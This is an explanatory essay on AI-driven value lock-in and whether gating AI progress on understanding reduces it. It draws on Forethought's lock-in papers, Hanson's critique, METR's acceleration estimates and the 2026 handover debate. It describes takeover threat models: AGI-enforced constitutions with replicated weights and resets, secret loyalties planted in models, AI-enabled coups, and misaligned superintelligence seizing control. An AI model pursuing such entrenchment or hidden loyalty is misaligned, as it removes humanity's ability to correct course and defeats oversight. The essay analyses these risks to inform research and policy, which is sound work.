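# Does slowing AI until it is understood reduce the risk of permanently entrenching bad values?

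## What are value lock-in and understanding-gated AI development?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values held by powerful actors are very likely to stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this, since people could give lasting power to a system that keeps applying the values it started with. If those values are bad, later generations may be unable to correct them. One suggested precaution is for AI developers to slow down, specifically by not building more capable systems until they understand the ones they already have.

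The worry is easier to see in an imagined case from 1800, in which British engineers train an AI system on the moral views of their day and put it in charge of making and enforcing the law, with enough backup copies that nobody can later remove it. *A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, describes a similar case. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) arrives in the 1800s, people try to align it to their values, and it ends up permitting slavery. The essay discusses whether this is a failure of alignment or a success. It seems fair to call it both, because the machine does what its makers wanted, even though what they wanted was terrible.

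Old books give some idea of what such a machine would have absorbed. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) tracked moral sentiment towards particular concepts in writing from 1800 to 2000. In the 1800s, slavery was on the border between virtue and vice, and democracy was viewed negatively, as subversive. Slavery moved towards vice over the next two centuries. A system trained on writing from the 1800s would therefore probably have treated slavery as a question on which decent people disagree, and a wide franchise as a danger. Animals would hardly have figured, since Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to cattle only in 1822.

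Part of the case is now real. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a language model of about 7 billion parameters only on English text from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century. Other researchers have trained a smaller one on London texts from 1800 to 1875. These models are far too weak to govern anything, and keeping later knowledge out of them is hard. Luo and colleagues mention a model with a 1930 cutoff that could still name the American president of 1936. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, also caution that work of this kind does not settle what people of the period believed. Nearly 98% of the 1913 model's training text comes from a single collection of library books. Enslaved people wrote few of those books, so "the moral views of 1800" would in practice have meant the views of people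 who got into print.

The same problem could arise at any time, including now. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that current methods of aligning AI, which train a model on people's stated preferences, also give the model those people's moral blind spots. Nobody can list today's blind spots with confidence.

### Lock-in, and when it is premature

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by what happens to uncertainty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) A feature of the future becomes locked in at a given time if two things hold:

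- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and only a reduced set of outcomes keeps any real probability.

Value lock-in applies this idea to what powerful actors care about. Many different values could have won out before lock-in, but afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a smaller subset of those values and is unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The three authors call this "global value lock-in". It need not be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is.

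They mean the uncertainty in the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. People can therefore live through a lock-in without noticing. An abolitionist in the machine's Britain might still expect victory within her lifetime, even though the observer, who knows how the machine works, has already ruled it out.

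In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change and what options they have. The wording becomes unclear when those actors were designed to dislike certain changes. For example, the machine of 1800 is able to free every enslaved person but never will. On a strict reading of "impossible to change", slavery is therefore not locked in there, which seems wrong.

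In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill agrees that the central cases of lock-in include those where rulers could change course but won't. He calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows, but notes that it is vague. Nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary cases where early events shape later ones. He therefore prefers to treat lock-in as a matter of degree. He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. No data support this estimate, but it shows how someone can take lock-in seriously without expecting a single event to settle the future.

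The uncertainty definition has a second weakness, which its authors admit. It does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current best guess about society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind. Uncertainty falls in both cases, yet hardly anyone would object to them equally. The authors also think some lock-in might be good, since people may want to make basic human rights permanent, or to keep an institution stable against everything except democratic votes and moral reflection.

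Premature lock-in is lock-in that happens before the values concerned have been examined well enough to find their flaws. Whether lock-in is premature therefore depends on the process and not on whether the values are correct. If the engineers of 1800 had fixed a correct value by luck, the lock-in would still have been premature. A society could also examine its values for centuries and still fix a bad one. Someone must judge when values have been examined well enough, and in 1800 the judges would have been the people with the flaw. Still, the term is useful because insufficient examination is a problem that extra time might plausibly fix.

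The process also matters because a value fixed at one date goes on to govern situations that nobody foresaw then. In 1800, farm animals lived on small farms, and factory farming was roughly a century and a half away. By 2020, about 70 billion land animals were killed for meat each year, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Indifference to animals was a smaller fault when people had fewer ways to act on it, and anyone examining that value in 1800 would have had to guess at the scale to come.

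### Fast development and gated development

In fast development, each developer trains a more capable model as soon as it has the money, chips and ideas to do so, however little it understands its current model. An understanding gate is a rule that a developer may not scale further until it shows that it understands its current models to a set standard. Weaker arrangements fall between these two, such as a gate with a low standard, or a gate on releasing models but not on training them.

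A pause of fixed length also belongs somewhere in the middle, but it differs from a gate because it provides time without ensuring that understanding improves. Under a gate, a developer must meet a standard of understanding before moving on, and one that met it in a week could move on in a week. The general slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in 2026 is primarily about pace. Any benefit for values could come from either the added time or the understanding, and each possibility needs its own argument.

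Interpretability is the research most often expected to provide this understanding. It explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, not from its outputs alone. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) is a small example that suits the case of 1800. The study trained a model on 37 novels by ten women, from Fanny Burney to George Eliot, and examined how it encoded themes such as marriage, class and duty. It used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler components that a person may be able to label. A researcher who found a component for duty would learn something about the model, but not whether the novelists were right about duty.

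How much a gate would slow AI development depends on how fast development is going without one. The best recent figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.

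The number is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true speed-up in capabilities could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It also reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the models' abilities. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real research tasks than the benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. METR's staff acknowledge part of the difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". On balance, it seems safe to say that progress is faster than a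 year ago, at least at Anthropic, and "twice as fast" is a reasonable central guess for tasks with clear answers.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a gate. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to build each new model and nine months to understand it, so understanding keeps up with three months to spare. Now halve the building time to six months. Without a gate, a new model arrives every six months, and the team trying to understand them falls three months further behind with each one. With a gate that forbids work on the next model until the team understands the last, a new model arrives every fifteen months. Faster building therefore makes the gate a proportionally larger slowdown, while also leaving more unexplained if there is no gate. AI assistance might shorten the nine months as well, but METR's figure doesn't cover that possibility because it concerns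 capabilities.

### Two views about what to prevent

People who worry about lock-in fear different outcomes. On the extinction-focused view, the priority is to prevent human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord describes that loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. In conversation with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and severely constrains people's lives. The label "extinction-focused" is a little narrow, because a surviving civilisation with terrible values can also count as a catastrophe on this view.

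A suffering-focused view gives special or overriding weight to preventing suffering, above all severe suffering. DiGiovanni describes a family of such views, ranging from strict ones, on which no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in certain kinds of suffering, to milder ones, on which a much greater amount of happiness can. People who hold these views worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Such suffering could arise without cruelty, as a by-product, if a civilisation spread through space and ran vast numbers of minds for its own purposes without caring how they fared.

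Many of those minds might be digital, meaning computer-based systems whose lives can go well or badly for them. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems could exist, and some theories of consciousness allow them while others do not. If they could exist, people could copy them cheaply and in enormous numbers, and locked-in indifference to them might then matter more than indifference to animals does now.

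The extinction-focused and s-risk-focused camps overlap. DiGiovanni points out that a person unsure which moral view is right has reason to favour actions that look good on many of them, and most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. That gives someone focused on extinction a reason to care about s-risks. The same uncertainty is also a reason to prevent extinction, because if humanity survives, it can keep thinking and perhaps find out that its priorities were wrong. DiGiovanni replies that survival keeps this option open only if people with roughly human values stay in control and can still coordinate, and that the futures with s-risks tend to be ones where they have lost control.

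If engineers had been building an AI system in 1800, a seven-year delay would have lasted until Parliament banned the slave trade, and a twenty-two-year delay until it passed a law against cruelty to cattle. Understanding the system better in 1800 would have shown them that its values on slavery matched their own. Would AI developers and the rest of society use extra time now to improve their values, or only to entrench them more competently? Which lock-ins would do the most harm, according to people who fear extinction and people who fear suffering? Can anyone detect a flawed value in an AI system before it becomes permanent, even if the people checking the system share the flaw?

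## How could AI make values or institutions permanent?

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, but none has succeeded. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what brought down or changed past governments and argue that advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

Death is the most obvious obstacle to making values or institutions permanent. Leaders die, and their successors often want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most fall for some other reason first. Democracies also change as one generation of voters replaces another. AI systems need not age, and if their owners keep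 copies in many places, no accident or assassin can get rid of them.

Invasion can also end a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can change a country even without conquering it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. This cause of change disappears only if no capable outsider is left, which AI could bring about. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), suggests that whoever first automates scientific research, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in technology.

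Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or when the population is strong enough to beat them. A government whose soldiers, police and engineers were all loyal AI systems would not need anyone's cooperation. It could also afford to watch everybody. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, though that comparison is very uncertain. At that price, one full-time AI guard per person would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing gets six times cheaper each decade, the slow end of the historical range they give, the cost would fall to about $2,400 by 2042. They think much less surveillance would be enough, because a regime would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

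New technology has also changed values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at "technological maturity", the point at which people have invented everything important. It might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker one catch up.

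### A constitution enforced by AI

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how someone might put these pieces together. Suppose that one country, alliance or company dominates the world after the invention of AGI and wants to make some constitution permanent. It could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
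2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, the rulers could build all military and police AI to obey the constitution, to stop anyone building AI that doesn't, and to defer to the AGI when a case is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places, so that no one disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, and use it to check that later versions still have the same goal after everything they have learned.

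No past state could do the last of these. American judges have to argue about what Madison and Hamilton would have thought of a new case, whereas MacAskill's court could bring them back and ask. Written law records only a little of what the people who wrote it thought, but a stored mind, whether an AGI or a computer emulation of a human brain, could answer questions nobody had thought of when it was made.

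The first step, reliably giving an AI system a chosen goal, is the hardest because nobody yet knows how to do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in needs only a fairly easy version of this, because AI of about human ability would be enough and its values would only have to be close to those of its makers. A dominant power could also ban competing systems, which would give it time to check its own with slow and expensive methods, including interpretability. If people never solve the problem but keep building more capable AI, the researchers expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world. So even if the first step failed, people would probably not remain free to change their minds.

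The scheme doesn't strictly need a dominant power. MacAskill points out that a single country could do the same within its borders, and that the result would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AI enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty.

### Copying errors and changes of mind

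Digital error correction might make it possible to store a mind for millions of years, even though hard drives fail quickly. In its simplest form, it means keeping several copies of each piece of data, comparing them regularly, and overwriting any copy that differs from the majority.

Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error hundreds of times less likely, so very high reliability takes only a few copies. Engineers have better codes than plain repetition, and similar methods protect calculations as well as storage.

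This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hit the building would destroy all five copies, so the third step of the scheme spreads them around the world. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Error correction guarantees that a program runs as written. It does nothing about changes that come from the program running correctly, and an AI that governs a country has to learn things. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, something it learns might shift them. This is value drift, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit it:

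- Operators can frequently reset a system to an earlier state that they have tested thoroughly.
- Where a job needs long experience, less experienced copies can supervise the experienced one and block any catastrophic action.
- For important decisions, several copies with slightly different backgrounds can judge the case separately and take a majority vote.
- Testers can put a system through simulated crises to see whether it stays loyal.

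Each method has gaps. A vote among copies removes random drift, but it won't help if a new argument moves every copy in the same direction. Tests miss a system that misbehaves only in a situation the testers cannot produce, such as being shown the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The paper proposes combining the methods and putting a system under extra supervision whenever such a case arises. It also acknowledges that if these AI systems can be harmed, constantly resetting and testing them could be a moral catastrophe in itself.

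The measures against drift would also work against moral progress. Suppose a later version of the machine of 1800 meets enough former slaves to conclude that slavery is wrong. Its operators reload the original, which reports, correctly by the standards of 1800, that the later version has gone badly off course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that their methods could suppress changes caused by reflection as well as changes that everyone would call corruption. An institution that was frightened enough of drift could forbid philosophical inquiry altogether, and then even incoherent values might last because nobody would examine them. They allow that all institutions willing to think hard about ethics might eventually reach similar conclusions. If so, only institutions that refused to do so could keep very different values indefinitely.

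### People and territory that stay the same

In the cases so far, the AI keeps values fixed. MacAskill also describes ways the people in charge, or their descendants, might stop changing.

Rulers might not die. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might also give biological rulers very long lives, but Sandberg's figure of four years suggests that a long life alone wouldn't add much. The copies matter more because they replace the colleagues and officers who would otherwise have plotted against him.

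Even mortal rulers could choose what their successors want. Most new minds may be AI systems whose makers select their preferences, and parents might one day be able to do something similar for children. MacAskill thinks the population of a permanent dictatorship would more likely support the regime than secretly hate it, because someone had designed them to support it, and the regime would then have little need to spy on them. Values could also become permanent without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works that way too, a well-meaning generation could end it by giving its children its own moral views.

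People might also change themselves. Nobody can now decide to believe something for ever, but with enough control over their own minds, a religious zealot could choose certainty that no evidence would shake, and a party loyalist could choose permanent loyalty. A preference is especially hard to undo if it includes the wish to keep it. MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people to make such changes too, since permanently hating whatever their community condemns would be a good way to prove their sincerity.

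The last mechanism is control of territory in space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it, and the initial division of space might last indefinitely. This would be true whether settlers took whatever they could reach, bought it at auction or followed an agreed rule. Settlement could also begin early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

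In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that an early lead in space would last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets now. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, high prices encourage people to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. The point about trade seems right. MacAskill accepts that owners might sell or give away star systems, though he thinks the starting division would still strongly shape the final one. The point about monopolies is weaker, because the American government had the power to break up Standard Oil, while nobody could force the owner of a star system that is impossible to conquer.

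### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need any of this to be perfect at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the regime lasts depends on how its chance of losing power in each period changes as the periods get longer. The numbers in the table are invented. In every column, the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first 10 years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before.

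| Time in power | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 10% per decade | If the risk stays at 10% per stage | If the risk halves with each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (1 stage) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 years (4 stages) | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 10,230 years (10 stages) | practically 0 | 35% | 81% |
| About 10.5 million years (20 stages) | practically 0 | 12% | 81% |
| About 1.4 trillion years (37 stages) | practically 0 | 2% | 81% |

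The first of these regimes never gets better at holding power, and it is very unlikely to last a thousand years. The regime with a 10% risk per stage has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving 20 stages. That already takes remarkable improvement, because the last stage is 5.2 million years long and carries no more risk than the first decade, yet the regime still fails eventually. The regime whose risk halves at each stage survives with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which settles at about 81% however many stages follow. In general, a regime has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if its risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

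Most of the danger to the successful regime comes early. Its total chance of failure is about 19%, and more than three quarters of that falls in the first 30 years. Anyone who wants to stop it should therefore do so before it looks permanent. MacAskill makes a related point when he says that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for real lock-in. The periods could also be more eventful than they sound. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human decision-making struggled to keep up. A government in charge for those 10 years would get a century's worth of new tools for staying there, and its opponents would still have to organise at the speed of meetings and elections. (The tools might help the opponents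 too, of course.)

The periods might not double, and the risk might not halve. The calculation shows only that weak control at the start can be followed by very long control later.

### Feasible and likely are different things

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly makes claims about what would be technically feasible, and its authors are surer of some than others. They call their arguments about preserving information and fending off threats solid. They are less certain about aligning AI and preventing drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid surprises by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they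 say the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

That 20% is a lower bound on the probability that someone could build such a society, not the probability that anyone will. The paper mentions that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never revise. For example, if there were a 50% chance that building such a society is feasible and a 10% chance that someone powerful would then do it, the chance of it happening would be 5%.

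There are reasons to think that somebody would try to lock in values or institutions. AI might make wars and upheavals come so fast that leaders would want much more stability just to survive their own lifetimes. Rivals who don't trust each other might accept an AI-enforced compromise because neither could break it later. Karnofsky adds that a society that decides against lock-in can change its mind the next year, but may not be able to reverse a decision in favour. Even a constant 0.1% chance of choosing lock-in each year would mean a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 years.

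MacAskill says it is not just feasible but "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. His closest numerical estimate is a guess that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, which would leave most of that variance unresolved in 2100.

### The case against

Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that the book confuses two processes. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the second, nobody takes over, and competition continues until the values that spread best become the most common. Evidence for one process is not evidence for the other, and Hanson thinks MacAskill's dramatic claims depend on the takeover.

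Hanson is right that they are different, but the distinction gives us something else to worry about and is not much of a reason to worry less. The shift from hunting and gathering to farming, described in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, shows how the competitive process can work. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. But farmland fed more people, the larger groups won the fights over territory, and eventually nearly everyone farmed. Competition among digital minds could likewise favour those that do nothing except work and copy themselves. If an outcome like that became predictable, it would meet the definition of value lock-in even if nobody had planned it.

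Hanson also says that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it still changes and rots. This objection works against the passages he quotes from the book, which rely heavily on immortality. It is weaker against *AGI and Lock-in*, where stability comes from resets, supervision and reloaded originals, because a firm cannot reload its founders. His objection still applies to changes in the outside world. Old software often fails because everything around it has changed, and a perfectly preserved AGI would face the same problem unless it learned, which would let its values drift.

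Hanson finds only one takeover scenario at all adequate, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind, and he thinks this unlikely. But a power might become dominant more gradually. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country from 15%, roughly where he puts China or the United States, to something like 95%. He adds that several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, in which case none would pull ahead.

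Hanson expects any ruler of Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which could end a lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this as the main exception to their argument. It offers little reassurance, because their definition requires a lock-in to last only millions of years.

Competition between human societies is a more serious problem for lock-in. Karnofsky relied on lock-in in his "most important century" essays, but he later named it as one of the series' two weakest points and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could plausibly remove ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the limits on a government's control at home, but he sees no similar reason to expect it to stop societies from attacking one another. He suggests that lock-in could still happen if one society got so far ahead that it had no rivals,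 if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easy to defend. He says he is far from confident in any of this. Assadi gives a similar list, arguing that it is hard to see how humanity could escape being shaped by competition without a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each of these has a 50% chance of coming about when the ones before it have not, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them does.

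Competition could also weaken the practices that keep values stable. An actor that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to design and test them carefully, so a rival that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip that work and expand faster. Over many generations of AI systems, those built without such checks might come to outnumber the rest. A power with no serious rivals could take as long as it liked to check its successors, so much of the disagreement about lock-in is about whether such a power will exist.

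Goldstein and Salib call it a strong assumption that a single institution would have uncontested military and economic dominance, and say the argument overlooks how institutions actually behave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the assumption to show that stability is feasible in at least one case, and they think it may not be needed in practice. MacAskill's treaties and defensible star systems are two ways that values or institutions might last without it. Goldstein and Salib also object that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with the leaders they are supposed to keep in power. This is a good objection to any ruler's assumption that his AI is loyal. But it is a doubt about whether people will solve alignment, and if they don't, the AI systems may decide which values and institutions last.

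An institution could try to protect its values by refusing to consider ideas that might change them. But a closed society learns more slowly than open ones, so it may lose out to them and its values may disappear. This is a real obstacle to lock-in in a world with several strong societies, but not if the closed society is the only one left.

A more general doubt is that no group has ever kept its values unchanged for anything like this long, and governments have seldom had much control over what their own cultures value. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long record of change doesn't prove that change will continue, but it doesn't show that history settles as the ball does. For that, he has to rely on the mechanisms themselves, which nobody has yet tried.

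Hanson's last objection is to the remedy MacAskill proposed in his book, a "long reflection" in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. This period would need institutions strong enough to hold back competition between nations, perhaps for centuries. Hanson thinks that institutions that powerful are themselves a likely route to lock-in, and that values would converge much faster under them than under continued competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers how the regulations he favours could themselves lead to lock-in.

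## Which lock-ins do extinction-focused and suffering-focused thinkers fear most?

A government that permanently protected basic rights and one that permanently tortured its prisoners would both count as lock-in, so anyone who worries about lock-in needs a view on which kinds would be worst. Extinction-focused thinkers mostly fear that humanity will lose control of its future, whether to AI, to a few powerful people or to an economy that no longer needs humans. Suffering-focused thinkers care more about who would be in pain afterwards, so they can dread even a future in which humans stay in control and do very well, because other beings might suffer in it.

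### Takeover by AI, or by the people who own it

The most familiar extinction-focused fear is that a misaligned superintelligence takes over. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the version held by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, citing Go, where programs took about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. It also argues that systems far more capable than people will very likely pursue goals, and that with anything like today's methods those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. The researchers expect this to lead to human extinction. The paper quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of this within 20 years, but also put the existential threat at more than 50%.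 His two estimates are so far apart that neither deserves much weight.

Such a takeover would also be a lock-in. DiGiovanni explains that an AI with goals judges every plan by its current goals, including any plan to change them, so it will generally try to make sure that its later versions and successors share those goals. Humans might survive this. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity lives on, but an AI runs everything according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. People who fear losing humanity's potential have reason to think this about as bad as extinction, because either outcome would produce almost nothing they care about.

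Other researchers worry about AI that does exactly what its owners want. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become easier:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
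- An insider at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on as they help to build their successors.
- A few people could have sole use of the best systems for strategy, weapons design, hacking or persuasion.

A secret loyalty is a hidden deviation, meaning a value in a model that its overseers (the people and institutions that set and check its values) did not intend and do not know about. Understanding the model better might expose it. An army of openly loyal robots is a different problem, because everyone can already see whom the robots obey, and studying their internal computations would only confirm it.

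How bad a coup would be depends a lot on who carries it out. By Ord's definition, a regime that nobody can escape is an existential catastrophe even if its rulers aren't especially cruel. A suffering-focused thinker would first ask how the rulers treated the people, animals and digital minds in their power.

### Losing out without a takeover

Humans might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to look after people.

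A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a strong interest in healthy, educated citizens who don't go on strike. Once most revenue comes from companies run by AI, those citizens cost the government money and bring in little, as can happen in a state that lives off oil. Voters could in principle vote for protection. But the companies would have more money to spend on politics, and AI systems would be writing much of what voters read, so people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep it in the others. Nobody has to intend any of this, and each AI system might be doing just what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with humans permanently unable to influence their future, which they call an existential catastrophe.

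One weakness in the argument is that people would still own the AI companies, at least at first, and governments could tax those owners and share out the money. That depends on whether voters can still make governments do so after losing the power to strike. Voters have more of that power now than they will have later, so this lock-in is one to prevent early.

The mildest-sounding lock-in that extinction-focused thinkers fear is a comfortable future. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a society with abundance, freedom and little obvious misery could still miss most of the value it might have had. One serious moral mistake might be enough, such as mistreating digital minds or making poor use of nearly everything beyond Earth.

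If the value of the future works like a product, a low score on one factor drags down the whole. Suppose ten moral questions matter and a society scores 80% on each. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best possible result. If value worked like an average instead, the same society would score 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible moral views make a near-best future a narrow target, but a reader who finds averages more natural has less to fear from such shortfalls.

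If they are right, survival is only a small part of the problem. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of surviving and would then achieve 20% of the possible value, for an expected 15%. Eliminating extinction risk would raise the expected value to 20%, while leaving that risk unchanged and making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 75%. These numbers are invented and ignore how hard each improvement would be. People who hold the extinction-focused view therefore have reason to care about flaws in a civilisation that is flourishing by ordinary standards.

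### The dispute over handing over control

In November and December 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about whether to hand power to a superintelligence that really wants what is good for people, if researchers solve alignment and build one. Critics call support for such a handover "handoverism". If people could never take the power back, the handover would be a value lock-in, however kind the AI was.

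Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's too. Others accept a handover with less enthusiasm. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. Like other extinction-focused thinkers, he fears extinction more than a handover. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would get to consent.

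The phrase "to our own satisfaction" matters because the engineers of 1800 could have satisfied themselves that their machine was fully aligned, and they would have been right. Their problem was a shared flaw, a mistaken value held by both the model and its overseers, which comparing the two can't reveal. Alexander's AI could at least change direction, and might reason its way past its makers' mistakes. But the more it could do that, the less its makers would know about where it would end up.

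OpenAI opposes handover in any form. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and says these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. It therefore considers an irreversible handover to a kind AI worse than giving up everything superintelligence could provide, while Alexander would presumably refuse to give up those benefits to avoid such a handover.

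Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made a related argument in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. OpenAI's site published it as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. He asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than any rival that relies on people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have every reason to let the AI systems run it. The same pressure throughout the economy would end what he calls human primacy, and he thinks many people in the industry quietly assume that this will happen. His mechanism is close to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also makes the dispute about intentions seem less important, because competition could cause a handover that no chief executive had chosen.

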